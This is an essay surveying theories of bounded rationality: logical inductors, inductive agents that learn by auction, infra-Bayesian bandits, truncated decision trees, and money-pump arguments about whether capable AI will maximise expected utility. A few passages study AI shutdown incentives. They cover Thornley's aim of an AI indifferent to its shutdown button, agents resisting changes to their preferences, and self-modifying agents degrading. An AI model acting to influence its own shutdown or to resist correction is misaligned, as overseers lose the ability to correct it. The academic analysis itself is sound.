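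The traders in this market are computer programs that place orders based on the prices. Suppose a trader can do simple arithmetic and assigns a lower probability than the market does to Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. It buys four shares of "1 + 1 = 2" at 90 cents, sells three of "1 + 1 ≠ 2" at 5 cents and sells one of Goldbach's conjecture at 98 cents. These trades cost it 3.60 − 0.15 − 0.98 = $2.47. If the conjecture is true, the trader's holdings are worth 4 − 1 = $3, a gain of $0.53. If the conjecture is false, the trader gains $1.53.

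Garrabrant and colleagues call a market a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits it. A trader is efficient if its computing time on day n grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Each day they value the trader's holdings in every way that the theorems proved so far leave open. The trader exploits the market if, across all days and valuations, its possible losses have a limit but its possible gains do not.

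For example, suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share every day. The trader risks 50 cents a day until the proof appears, but then gains 50 cents a day, and its total gains grow without limit, so the market isn't a logical inductor.

The logical induction criterion is weaker than the usual ban on Dutch books, which every limited reasoner violates. A logical inductor can lose money to a trader who knows more, as long as it eventually learns enough to stop the losses.

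The criterion also applies to statements that nobody can settle. Suppose A and B can't be proved, but "A or B" can. A trader buys ten shares of A at 20 cents and ten of B at 30 cents, for $5. Once "A or B" is proved, the trader's shares are together worth at least $10, although it may never learn which of the two statements is true. If the market kept offering these prices, the trader could exploit it. A logical inductor must therefore learn how statements are related as well as which ones are true.

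### How a digit of pi comes to cost ten cents

Suppose a market prices a series of statements that certain digits of pi are 7s, and the positions grow so quickly that on day n nobody can compute the nth digit in the series. If the price stays at 6 cents, a trader can buy a share whenever the price is below 9 cents, while holding at most one unsettled share at a time. About one share in ten will pay $1, so the trader gains about 4 cents per share on average. It can continue indefinitely with limited losses, and so exploits the market. If the price stayed above 10 cents, another trader could exploit the market by selling. Prices in a logical inductor must therefore approach 10 cents.

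The proof assumes that no efficient method can pick out positions where the frequency of 7s differs from one in ten, even if the method uses the market's prices. The digits of pi appear to satisfy this assumption.

Dai had asked in 1999 what justifies a probability of 1/10 when someone has to guess a single unknown digit. Logical induction justifies it by the rate at which similar statements turn out to be true. But the theorem concerns an endless series of digits and doesn't determine the right price for any one of them. A market that priced "the 100!-th digit of pi is a 7" at 90 cents for a day could still be a logical inductor, because traders can gain only a limited amount from a single bad price.

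Logical inductors can also learn patterns that nobody has proved. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but there is no general proof of this. The only way to check an input is to run the program on it, which takes much longer for larger inputs. After enough successful checks, by day n a logical inductor will assign a probability close to 1 to the claim that the program outputs 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if running it would take a million days. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

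This partly supplies what Dai found missing in the Gödel machine, which can't rewrite itself on evidence weaker than proof. However, the theorem covers only patterns that an efficient program can generate, and an isolated famous conjecture may not belong to such a pattern.

### Setting the prices

Garrabrant and his colleagues proved that a computer can run such a market. Their algorithm lists all efficient traders and combines them into one large trader, adding more each day. Each trader has a budget it can't exceed, and those further down the list trade in smaller amounts, so the total stays finite. The algorithm then searches for prices at which the combined trader can gain at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars on day n, whichever statements turn out to be true. The combined trader's total gain therefore can't exceed 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = $1. If any trader exploited the market, the combined trader would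 too, so none of them does.

Suitable prices exist because the traders must change their trades gradually as prices change. Consider the statement "the price of this statement is below 50 cents today". A share is worth $1 if the price is below 50 cents and nothing otherwise. If a trader switched abruptly from buying to selling at 50 cents, no price would be stable. A trader that buys less and less as the price rises, and eventually starts to sell, must reach a price at which it does neither. The same requirement allows a logical inductor to hold accurate beliefs about its own beliefs without paradox.

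### No guarantee by a given date

Logical inductors are far too slow to use. Garrabrant and his colleagues present them as a theoretical model, much as AIXI is a model of learning that no computer can run. They hope that practical methods will also let simple programs correct one another's inconsistencies.

The theory also can't give the user a computable formula for how long to wait. For any provable statement and any price below $1, such a formula would give a date after which the statement's price stays above that level. Someone who had it could decide whether any statement is provable by searching for a proof while checking whether the statement's price was ever too low after one of these dates. One of the two searches would eventually succeed, because the price of an unprovable statement always settles at a value below $1. But no computer can decide provability in general, so no such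 formula exists.

*AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that the theory also gives no upper limit on what a reasoner with a given amount of computing power can achieve, and no useful estimates of how much computation a particular task will need.

Someone deciding whether to act on Goldbach's conjecture would like the market to concentrate on statements that bear on it, but the algorithm has no way to direct it there. It leaves out the value of computation, or which computations are worth doing, so it gives no way to decide when to stop computing a digit and place the bet, as Savage asked.

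### Options the agent never takes

An agent that uses these prices as probabilities and maximises expected utility may go on choosing the worse of two options forever. Suppose that every day the agent can take either $5 or $10, and that it relies on bets about what it will receive if it takes each one. A trader with most of the market's money bets that taking the $5 will yield $5 and that taking the $10 will yield nothing, so the agent takes the $5. The bets about the $10 are void because the agent didn't take it, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

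One remedy is for the agent to try every option occasionally at random. This is dangerous if some options are disastrous. It also fails in some problems like Newcomb's, because a predictor may respond to the agent's usual choice, and a rare random choice hardly affects that.

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid the question of what reward an untaken option would have given. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option in each round and attach a number to it, called the hypothesis's promise. A boundedly rational inductive agent meets two conditions.

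- No overestimation: in the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- Coverage: if a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its recommendations, and the results must justify rejecting it.

The second condition depends on the hypothesis's record, which is

Σ over the test rounds of (reward − promise).

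The agent can keep rejecting a hypothesis only if the hypothesis's record falls without limit. Suppose a hypothesis always recommends option A and promises a reward of 0.8. If A yields 0.5 on average in the tests, the record falls by an average of 0.3 per test and reaches about −30 after a hundred tests, so the agent can keep rejecting the hypothesis. If A yields 0.85, the record rises, and the agent must eventually raise its own estimate to at least 0.8. Because it may not overestimate, it must then receive at least that much on average.

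Neither condition is enough by itself. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses. An agent can also cover every hypothesis without testing any of them by always estimating 1, because no hypothesis can promise more than that.

### Learning by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction in every round. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises from that action, up to the amount of money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that hypothesis pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much therefore lose money until they can no longer win.

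Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, such as 1/(n × i²) for hypothesis number i in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance grows without limit over time, so the agent never permanently rules one out after a run of bad luck. But the combined allowance for all hypotheses in a single round shrinks towards zero (it is about 0.0016 in round 1,000), so the agent's average overestimation does too. The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and the paper proves that no such agent can manage with the same amount.

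Suppose that in each round the agent can take either a certain payment or a payment equal to a distant binary digit of pi. The agent covers a hypothesis that promises exactly the certain payment, and others that promise slightly less than 0.5 for the digit. All of these keep their promises, so the agent must learn to earn at least the larger of the two amounts on average. If it can't predict the digits, then in all but a vanishing share of rounds it has to take the certain payment when that payment is above 0.5 and the digit when the certain payment is below 0.5.

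The same argument gives two general results. First, if each round includes an option with a guaranteed reward, and the agent can efficiently identify that option, the agent will earn at least that reward on average. A trader therefore can't keep pumping money out of an agent that is free to walk away. Second, if an option's rewards look random to the agent around some average, the agent will earn at least that average. In such cases the agent comes to behave like an expected utility maximiser without calculating any expected utilities.

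This defence of averages relies on the long run, like the gambler argument that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms improved on. It doesn't help with a choice someone faces only once. Oesterheld and colleagues acknowledge that their theory can't determine the odds at which to bet on Goldbach's conjecture, and they think no theory could.

### Predicted agents and games

Logical omniscience can make a decision problem contradictory. Oesterheld and colleagues consider a simplified version of the seller with the two boxes. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in this problem, and nothing otherwise. An omniscient agent that knew it would choose A would also know that B was worth 1, and would choose B. If it knew it would choose B, it would choose A. So no agent can both know its choice and make the best one in this problem. The inductive agent finds that B pays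 nothing whenever it chooses B, while the hypothesis that A pays 0.5 always proves correct, so it comes to choose A nearly every time.

In Newcomb's problem the agent learns to take one box, as evidential decision theory recommends. It learns from what follows its choices, without working out what would have happened if it had chosen differently.

Two such agents can also learn to cooperate. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if a pattern of play gives both players more than they could guarantee themselves, there are two agents that settle as close to it as one likes. With Hofstadter's payoffs, each player can guarantee itself $1 by defecting, so two agents can settle on cooperation and get $3 each. Each agent considers only its reward in the current round, so the threat of later punishment doesn't explain their cooperation. Cooperation can last if one agent happens to defect whenever the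 other is testing a hypothesis that recommends defection. Each test then yields only $1, even if the hypothesis predicted $5.

The theorem shows that cooperation is consistent with this kind of rationality, whereas in standard game theory it is irrational to cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma. But the theorem doesn't predict cooperation. Two agents could instead take turns exploiting each other, for an average of $2.50 each, or cooperate in only a tenth of the rounds, for an average of $1.20.

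The theory guarantees only that the agent will eventually do well, and the agent can make any finite number of terrible choices first. It must also test hypotheses that predict higher rewards than it expects to earn, even if a test requires drinking from an unlabelled laboratory bottle. The theory assumes that no bad result can end the series of decisions. Russell and Subramanian's standard counts early mistakes, but programs that meet it are usually much harder to find.

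### Hypotheses that leave things out

Many theories of learning assume that one of the learner's hypotheses describes its environment correctly. That assumption can fail when the environment contains other agents as complex as the learner. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the example of Alice and Bob, who play a game and each assume that the other's strategy belongs to a certain set. To do well against every strategy in the set, Alice may need a strategy outside it, which would make Bob's assumption about her false.

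Computer scientists usually ask only that a learner do nearly as well as the best strategy in some fixed collection. This is hard if the collection is very large, and often impossible if it is infinite. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, who also writes as Diffractor, introduced a different approach, called infra-Bayesianism, in a series of posts in August 2020. Their agent uses hypotheses that describe only part of the environment, and plans for the worst case in everything those hypotheses leave open.

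Kosoy and Pathak study a simple version in which the agent repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms. A hypothesis h assigns to each arm x a set of probability distributions over outcomes. Each set is closed and convex, so it contains every mixture of its members. One hypothesis is true, but the agent doesn't know which. In each round the agent chooses an arm, and an adversary picks any distribution that the true hypothesis allows for that arm. The agent then sees an outcome y drawn from this distribution and receives the reward r(x, y).

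The value of an arm under hypothesis h is its lowest expected reward,

v_h(x) = min over P in h(x) of E_P[r(x, y)],

and V* is the value of the best arm under the true hypothesis. The agent's regret after T rounds is T × V* minus the total reward it can expect. This is Gilboa and Schmeidler's maxmin rule, except that the agent also has to learn which set of probabilities is the right one.

Suppose that under the true hypothesis, lever A pays $1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.9 that may change from round to round, and lever B pays $1 with a probability of exactly 0.5. A is worth 0.3 and B is worth 0.5, so V* is 0.5. An agent that always pulls B has no regret, even if A would have paid out 90% of the time, and it doesn't need a theory of how A's probability changes.

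### A learner that runs in reasonable time

Kosoy and Pathak found a fast learner for the special case in which a hypothesis specifies some linear relations between the arm and the average outcome and leaves the rest open. The simpler of their two methods works as follows.

1. Start with a deliberately small set of average outcomes that the agent thinks possible for each arm.
2. Choose the arm with the best worst case over this set. If the set contains no outcome at all for some arm, choose that arm, in order to learn about it.
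3. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes.
4. If the average lies outside the set, enlarge the set to include it. Then return to step 2.

Because the set starts out small, the worst cases look better than they are. The agent therefore chooses arms that may be good, and either gets the reward it predicted or learns something. It never has to learn about possibilities that the adversary doesn't use. The number of times it enlarges the set grows only with the logarithm of n.

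This method's regret is roughly n + T/√n, ignoring constants and logarithms. With a million rounds, the best choice is blocks of 10,000, and the regret is about 10,000 + 10,000 = 20,000, or 0.02 per round. Their main method reduces the regret to roughly √T, or 1,000 in this example (0.001 per round). No learner can do much better than √T in the worst case. Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) had already achieved √T for a broader class of problems, but did not show that a computer could do the calculations in reasonable time.

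The special case is narrow, since the agent's choices have no effect on what it will face later. Kosoy and Pathak also proved that several small generalisations make the problem NP-hard, so no fast method can solve them in general unless P = NP.

Other work allows for such effects. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (2025) includes hypotheses that recommend one action in each situation and predict only that the action's reward, plus a score for the situation it leads to, will be at least a certain amount on average. These hypotheses resemble the promises in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory, but they can cover more than one step. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compares agents of this kind with ordinary reinforcement learning agents, which learn from rewards over many steps.

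The guarantee is only as strong as the agent's most informative true hypothesis. If its only true hypothesis allows any reward from 0 to 1 for every arm, V* is 0 and an agent that learns nothing has no regret. Measuring success against V* also assumes that the worst case is the right standard. A proof that an agent can learn to follow the maxmin rule will not persuade someone who considers the rule too pessimistic. The rule is easier to defend, however, when the unmodelled part of the world includes opponents.

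### Decision trees that grow

Kosoy and Pathak's agent knows every possible outcome in advance, though not necessarily how likely each one is. The economist Hammond drops this assumption in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2025). He calls a decision tree enlivened if it acquires branches that the agent had left out because the full tree was too large to model.

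One of Hammond's examples is Odysseus, who orders his crew to tie him to the mast so that he can listen to the Sirens without steering towards them. Economists usually treat this as a story about changing tastes. Hammond looks instead at the sorceress Circe's earlier advice to Odysseus, which adds new dangers and options to his decision tree.

The simplest kind of enlivenment adds a new branch partway along an existing one. At that point, chance determines whether the agent continues along the original tree or takes the new branch. Other economists have modelled surprises by assuming a complete space of possible states and an agent who is aware of only some of them. Hammond objects that nobody could write down such a space, and compares it to the Aleph, the point in a Jorge Luis Borges story from which one can see everything in the universe at once.

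Hammond's agent cuts off the decision tree where it can no longer model what follows and replaces the missing part with an estimate of what it would turn out to be worth. The agent then works backwards from the ends of the tree as usual. Suppose staying in a job has a utility of 0.6. Moving abroad has an even chance of leading to a familiar kind of life worth 0.3 or to one the agent can't describe but values at 0.8. Moving is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.55, so the agent stays. If it had estimated the unknown life at 1, moving would be worth 0.65 and the agent would move.

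Hammond argues that the case for maximising expected utility in complete trees also applies to these shortened ones. His earlier arguments required, for example, a continuity axiom and that choices in any tree depend only on the range of consequences available. The new result replaces consequences with estimates wherever the agent has cut off the tree. He thinks Simon's idea of satisficing applies better to choosing which model to analyse than to choosing an action within a model.

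Chess programs work in a similar way. Published tables give perfect play for every position with at most seven pieces, but a game begins with 32. In most other positions, a program looks ahead as far as it can and evaluates the positions it reaches. One method, Monte Carlo tree search, relies on simulated continuations of the game.

This partly answers Allbright's complaint that expected utility makes sense only for futures one can specify. Someone deciding whether to have a child can leave most of the future out of the tree and use a number to estimate its value. This also gives a formal representation of the small problems that Savage thought people must isolate, but it provides no rule for where to cut the tree or what number to use. The chess program's estimates can be tested against the results of many games, but a prospective parent has no comparable way to test an estimate of how much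 an unfamiliar life will be worth to them.

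## Whether agents that depart from expected utility lose by it, 2007 to 2026

Hanson thought fear of exploitation was a weak reason for people to be consistent. In 2007 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro used the same risk to predict how machines would behave. He argued that a self-improving AI would come to maximise expected utility, because otherwise it would waste resources it could have used for its goals. Yudkowsky developed the argument, and *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?* (Bales 2023) sets it out roughly as follows.

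1. If an agent's preferences violate one of the axioms, someone can offer it a series of trades that guarantees it a loss.
2. Sufficiently capable AI systems will not be open to such losses.
3. They will therefore satisfy the axioms and behave as if they maximised expected utility.

Bales adds that this conclusion is useful only if it helps to predict what an AI will do.

Philosophers normally use money pumps to argue about what rationality requires, whereas Omohundro's argument forecasts how machines will behave. Even if rationality requires following a rule, a successful machine may break it.

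### Losses without a dealer

An agent with inconsistent preferences can lose even when nobody is trying to exploit it. Omohundro imagined someone who prefers Berkeley to San Francisco, San Jose to Berkeley and San Francisco to San Jose, and so wastes a lot of time on taxi rides. Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, describes Alice, who makes three trades.

| | Apples | Oranges |
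|---|---|---|
| At the start | 8 | 1 |
| After trading 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 |
| After trading 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 |
| After trading 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 |

Alice ends up with three fewer apples and no more oranges than she started with. Her strategy is dominated, meaning that another strategy (here, not trading) is better in some respect she cares about and worse in none. No single exchange rate explains her trades, because she paid four apples for each orange and then sold oranges for two and three apples.

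The same reasoning applies to a hospital administrator who cares only about saving as many lives as possible. If he pays $1 million for a liver transplant that saves one child, and turns down ten dialysis machines that each cost $100,000 and save three lives, he could have saved 30 people with the same money. If no reallocation of the money would save more lives, his choices fit a consistent price per life, even if he would never name one. The fit is only approximate when some options are too large for his budget. The argument doesn't determine what the price should be, or whether he should value a child's life more than a grandparent's.

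These examples concern trade-offs between goods, and the step from them to expected utility needs more support than the often-cited theorems provide. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent who satisfies the axioms acts like an expected utility maximiser, but their theorem is not about losses. Dutch book theorems are, but they restrict beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem shows that undominated policies maximise expected utility for some set of probabilities, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. The first premise therefore requires a separate money pump for each axiom. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson's 2022 book *Money-Pump Arguments* contains the most careful set of these.

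### A penny to avoid any risk

According to Bales, there are money pumps for completeness, transitivity and independence, but nobody has found one for continuity. Suppose an agent prefers A to B and B to C, but would never give up B for a gamble between A and C, however small the chance of C. Let A− be A minus a penny, and suppose the agent still prefers it to B. It must then also prefer A− to every gamble between A and C, so it will pay a penny to avoid any chance of C, even one in a trillion.

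Paying the same price for an ever smaller benefit isn't a guaranteed loss, even if it looks foolish, because each payment removes a real risk. Bales imagines an AI that considers infinite suffering infinitely bad and would pay a fixed amount to remove any chance of it, however small. A swindler might offer to produce infinite value for £100, but the AI need not be easy to exploit, because it would have to consider whether the swindler was lying and whether £100 could do more for the same cause elsewhere.

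Someone who wants to keep the argument can drop continuity and use a weaker theory of choice, which rules out less behaviour, or assume continuity to simplify the model without claiming that every capable agent satisfies it. Bales takes the second option seriously. The forecast can therefore be kept even though the argument fails for continuity, but it no longer follows from avoiding losses alone.

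### Trading down between two jobs

Completeness matters more, because an agent with incomplete preferences cannot have a single utility function, and Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms assume completeness. Suppose a musician is offered a teaching job, A, and a place in an orchestra, B, and prefers neither to the other. A− is the same teaching job for $100 a year less. She prefers A to A−, but $100 is too little to settle the choice between teaching and the orchestra, so she has no preference between B and A− either. Philosophers call her lack of preference between A and B a preferential gap, and by Savage's test it isn't indifference.

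She holds the offer of A. Someone offers her B in exchange, and she accepts because she does not prefer A to B. The same person then offers her A− in exchange for B, and she accepts again. She has lost $100 a year, even if she knew about both offers in advance.

But the musician's preferences don't require her to make either trade. The collector who paid to get her own painting back, by contrast, preferred each new painting to the one she held. The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposed a rule against choosing any option worse than one already turned down. Under this rule, the musician can't trade B for A− because she has already turned down A, so she keeps B and loses nothing.

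The rule would be less attractive if it sometimes made an agent act against its preferences, but it never does so if the agent has transitive preferences, knows which offers are coming and plans for them. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between X and Y. If X is worse than A, the rule tells the agent to take Y. This goes against its preferences only if Y is worse than X. But then Y is also worse than A, by transitivity, so giving up A could only lead to something worse, and an agent that looked ahead would not have given it up.

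Gustafsson has a stronger version of the money pump, in which the agent's preferences compel every step. It relies on a principle he calls decision-tree separability, under which an option's rationality depends only on what the agent can still reach. Thornley's rule violates this principle because it depends on an offer that is no longer available. It is debatable whether a rational person may follow such a rule, but the principle is doubtful as a forecast about machines, since a designer can easily build one that remembers what it has turned down.

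Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, had already argued that rationality does not require complete preferences. He replaced transitivity with Suzumura consistency, a weaker condition that forbids only cycles containing a strict preference. The musician's preferences satisfy it. Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, adapted Bradley's rule for choosing with incomplete preferences to series of decisions. At each point the agent considers the plans acceptable to it and excludes any that was worse than another acceptable plan at an earlier choice. Petersen proved that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain. With backward induction, in which the agent works out its later choices first, the result holds even if the chance of an event depends on what the agent plans to do afterwards, as in some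 versions of Newcomb's problem.

### Missing the better pizza

An agent with incomplete preferences can also lose by being too cautious. *Why Not Subagents?*, a post by John Wentworth and David Lorell, compares such an agent to a committee that rejects any trade that makes one of its members worse off. If the committee has a mushroom pizza and is offered anchovy in exchange, it refuses because its members disagree about whether anchovy is better. They all prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the committee never finds out that it could then have swapped the anchovy for pepperoni.

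Wentworth and Lorell concluded that the committee's members would do better to sign a contract in advance to accept certain trades, perhaps with some probability, so that the committee ended up with pepperoni more often and mushroom less often. Such contracts would tend to complete its preferences. Thornley replied that the committee loses because it doesn't look ahead. If it knows that anchovy leads to pepperoni, it can see that keeping mushroom is worse than making both trades, and it will trade without any contract. If it doesn't look ahead, it won't notice what it missed, so it has no reason to change.

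A designer who looks ahead could still complete the preferences of a short-sighted agent. Thornley's numbers show that this helps only in some environments. Suppose the agent must choose between A and B. In environment 1, choosing B leads to a later offer of A+, which is better than A, and in environment 2, choosing A leads to a later offer of B+, which is better than B. The agent chooses A with probability p. It misses an improvement if it chooses A in environment 1 or B in environment 2. If the environments are equally likely, the chance of this is

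0.5p + 0.5(1 − p) = 0.5,

whatever p is, so the designer gains nothing by fixing the choice. If environment 1 has a probability of 0.6, always choosing B reduces the chance of a miss to 0.4. An agent that looks ahead can reduce it to zero and keep its incomplete preferences.

Wentworth objected that looking ahead isn't enough, because real agents seldom know which trades they will meet. Thornley answered that the agent can treat an uncertain offer as a lottery. If taking anchovy brings an even chance of being offered pepperoni, and the committee would accept that offer, then taking anchovy amounts to a lottery with equal chances of pepperoni and anchovy. The committee may prefer this lottery to the mushroom pizza, prefer the mushroom pizza, or have no preference between them. In each case, it can choose without adopting a dominated strategy. Wentworth still suspected that small examples like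 these leave out most of the trades a real agent might meet. He also suspected that the pressure towards complete preferences would be stronger in a larger world, but neither he nor Thornley had a result about such a world.

### Whether the gaps close over time

Another objection is that Thornley's rule gradually completes the agent's preferences. Once the musician has turned down A for B, she must treat B as better than A−, although she had no preference between them before. After enough decisions, she might behave exactly like someone with complete preferences. Thornley partly conceded this, but pointed out that she would first have to face a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

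Petersen answered with the example of a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, an observer can predict where it will end up, but this doesn't show that the mule prefers hay, because both plans were acceptable at the start and it picked one arbitrarily. Petersen also considered agents that meet options they had never thought of. If no new options appear, no gaps in the agent's preferences close. If new ones do appear, the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how complete those preferences can become.

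This preserves the difference between what the agent prefers and what it happens to do, but the difference may not be enough for Thornley's purpose. He wanted to design an AI with no preference between futures in which someone presses its shutdown button and futures in which nobody does, so that it would not spend resources on influencing the button. If such an AI arbitrarily picks a plan in which nobody presses the button, it might carry out that plan as firmly as if it had preferred it.

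Thornley also acknowledged that an agent may have no reason to keep its preferences incomplete. If it prefers x to y, it will resist a change that reverses the preference, because its future self would choose y. If it has no preference between them and acquires one for x, its future self will choose x, which the present agent doesn't mind. It may therefore let someone else complete its preferences, or complete them itself. The need to avoid losses neither forces an agent to complete its preferences nor stops it from doing so.

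### Three ways to handle a later change of mind

Whether agents that violate independence lose by it depends on how they handle the choices they expect to make later. Decision theorists distinguish three kinds of chooser by how they do this.

- A naive chooser starts on whichever plan looks best now, without asking whether she will stick to it.
- A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best plan that she would actually carry out.
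- A resolute chooser, which the philosopher Edward McClennen described in 1990, picks the best plan and carries it out even if she later prefers something else.

The agent with r(p) = p² who makes the Allais choices values A, a guaranteed $1 million, at 1 and the gamble B at 0.9901. A and B differ only if one of the first eleven tickets is drawn, in which case B gives a 10/11 chance of $5 million instead of the guaranteed $1 million.

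Suppose she holds B. Before the draw, a dealer offers to swap it for A if she pays a small fee. If the winning ticket is among the first eleven, the dealer tells her so, but not which one. He then offers to swap her million for the 10/11 chance of $5 million, for a second fee. That chance is now worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65 to her, while the million is worth 1.

If she is naive, she pays the first fee because she prefers A to B, then pays the second to swap back. This is a money pump, because whichever ticket wins, she gets what B would have paid her, minus one or two fees.

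If she is sophisticated, she foresees that she would swap back and that the first fee would buy her nothing, so she keeps B and the dealer earns nothing. But she would pay for A together with a promise that the dealer will not make his second offer, as long as the fees total less than 0.0099. By the standard of dominated strategies, this is also a loss, because she would be paying to remove an option she could have refused.

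If she is resolute, she buys A, refuses the second offer and loses nothing. But she then turns down a chance she values at 1.65 for a million she values at 1. An expected utility maximiser never has to choose between these three approaches, because her preferences satisfy independence, so outcomes that can no longer happen do not affect her preference between those that still can.

Resolute choice breaks Gustafsson's separability principle, as Thornley's rule does, but it demands more of the agent. The musician who refuses A− gives up nothing she wants, because she doesn't prefer it to B, whereas the resolute gambler acts against a preference she has at that moment. Parfit's objection that it may be rational to adopt a plan but not to carry it out therefore applies to the gambler. But an updateless agent that pays in counterfactual mugging does much the same thing, and Petersen regards updatelessness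 as an informal version of resolute choice. Garrabrant's couple are also resolute when they move to Atlanta after the job in California falls through. Agents that violate independence can therefore avoid being pumped, but it remains open whether a capable agent could and would bind itself in this way.

### Whether capable agents avoid losses

The second premise seems plausible because developers facing competition, and perhaps AI systems themselves, will work hard to make AI capable. Bales agrees that this will probably make AI less exploitable, but doubts that it will eliminate the weakness.

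Successful institutions tolerate it. Suppose Alice, Bob and Carol sit on a company's board and vote on three plans.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Z | X | Y |
| Bob | X | Y | Z |
| Carol | Y | Z | X |

Suppose that on a board of three, two members prefer X to Y, two prefer Y to Z and two prefer Z to X. The board then has circular preferences, although each member's preferences are consistent. Many companies decide by majority vote despite severe competition, presumably because the danger from circular preferences is small or the other benefits of voting outweigh it. Bales also cites psychological work suggesting that many animals satisfy the axioms more closely than people do. A creature that makes finer distinctions has more preferences to keep consistent.

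An inconsistency harms an agent only if another agent exploits it or circumstances happen to have the same effect. An exploiter must know about the inconsistency, want to exploit it and control the goods involved. Someone in that position could often lie or make threats instead, which also works on expected utility maximisers. Being consistent takes effort that could have gone into other things, such as understanding the stock market better. Exact expected utility maximisation also requires an impractical amount of computation if the agent represents the world in detail.

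Bales concludes that developers will push AI towards approximate consistency, mainly in situations it is likely to meet and where someone might exploit it. Yudkowsky attached a similar caveat to his own argument, granting that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation. But he argued that if a powerful AI goes in circles only because avoiding them is too hard for it to compute, people will not be able to see the circles either, so they may reasonably treat it as coherent. This defends the model as a tool for human observers, but it helps less with an AI whose mistakes are simple enough for a person to notice.

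### Reasons to reform

An agent might also remove its own inconsistencies, but the researcher Katja Grace questioned whether it would have a reason to. Suppose it values an apple at exactly $1 and also at exactly $2. By trading back and forth at these prices, it can move between very different amounts of money without ever making a trade it dislikes, so in this sense it is indifferent between all of them, including those that leave it poorer. It can then approve of becoming more consistent, but equally of becoming less so. Similarly, a person who pays a penny to trade her way back to what she started with has lost the penny but has also enjoyed a series of improvements by her own standards, and it isn't clear why only the penny should count.

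One answer is that the pressure to be consistent comes from outside the agent. Evolution removes animals that waste energy switching back and forth between options, and developers discard programs that score badly, so the agent's own opinion of its preferences hardly matters. Like bounded optimality, this argument takes the designer's point of view, and it supports consistency only in what the selection process measures.

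Self-improvement may also make an imperfect agent worse. Everitt and colleagues had shown that the ability to rewrite itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examined agents that fall slightly short of perfect rationality. Their agent receives a utility between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts future utility by a factor γ < 1 per step, so it can expect a total discounted utility of at most 1/(1 − γ).

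Suppose its choices can fall short of the best by up to ε. In the worst case, the loss after t steps, measured from that time onwards, is

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the maximum is 10. The possible loss starts at 0.01, reaches about 1 after 45 steps and can be the full 10 after 67. The loss can grow because the agent discounts the future. A change that will ruin its performance much later barely lowers the value it calculates now, so the change falls within the permitted error.

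An agent that always chooses perfectly but has slightly wrong goals does not deteriorate like this. If its utility for each step is off by up to 0.01, its loss is at most 2 × 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.2. Tětek and colleagues found similar fixed limits for agents with slightly wrong beliefs or discount rates, because such agents never make a change that looks harmful to them.

These worst cases count against the assumption that an agent which is nearly an expected utility maximiser will turn itself into a better one. They assume that the agent can change itself in any way at any time and that nobody corrects it. They do not show that a typical agent would get worse.

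### Any behaviour maximises something

In 2018 the AI researcher Rohin Shah argued that even if the first two premises were true, and every capable AI acted as if it maximised expected utility, we could not infer from this alone whether AI pursues goals in the ordinary sense. His argument, as summarised in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, is that any behaviour maximises some utility function, but not all behaviour is goal-directed. For example, a robot that only twitches maximises a function that assigns a utility of 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else.

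An agent caught in a money pump can still be maximising some utility function. Bales describes an agent who starts with an apple and pays a penny each time to swap it for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple. The agent might value a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third, in which case each penny bought what it wanted most at the time. Like adding regret to the outcomes of the Allais gambles, this kind of redescription makes expected utility theory trivial unless something limits which redescriptions are allowed.

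Forecasting an AI's behaviour therefore requires restricting what its utility function can be about. A defender can point out that developers usually score AI systems by later results, such as whether a program works, and that this training would penalise a machine that valued going in circles. That is a good reason to expect AI to care about outcomes, but it comes from facts about training, not from the axioms. Bales suggests studying current systems, or arguing that successful agents will tend to have simple goals. He then asks whether knowing an AI's goals might be more informative than knowing that it maximises expected utility.

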